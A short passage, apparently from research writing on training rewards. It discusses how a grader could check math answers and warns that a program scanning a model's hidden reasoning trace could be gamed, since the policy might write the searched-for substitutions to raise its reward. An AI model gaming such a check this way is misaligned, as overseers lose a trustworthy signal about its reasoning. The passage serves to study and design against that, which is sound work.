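Mathematics problems may have no action log, so the grader would have to repeat the calculation. Alternatively, a separate program could search the hidden trace for the substitution and give the grader only a yes or no. But then part of the reward would depend on the trace again, and the policy could increase its reward by writing substitutions for the program to find.
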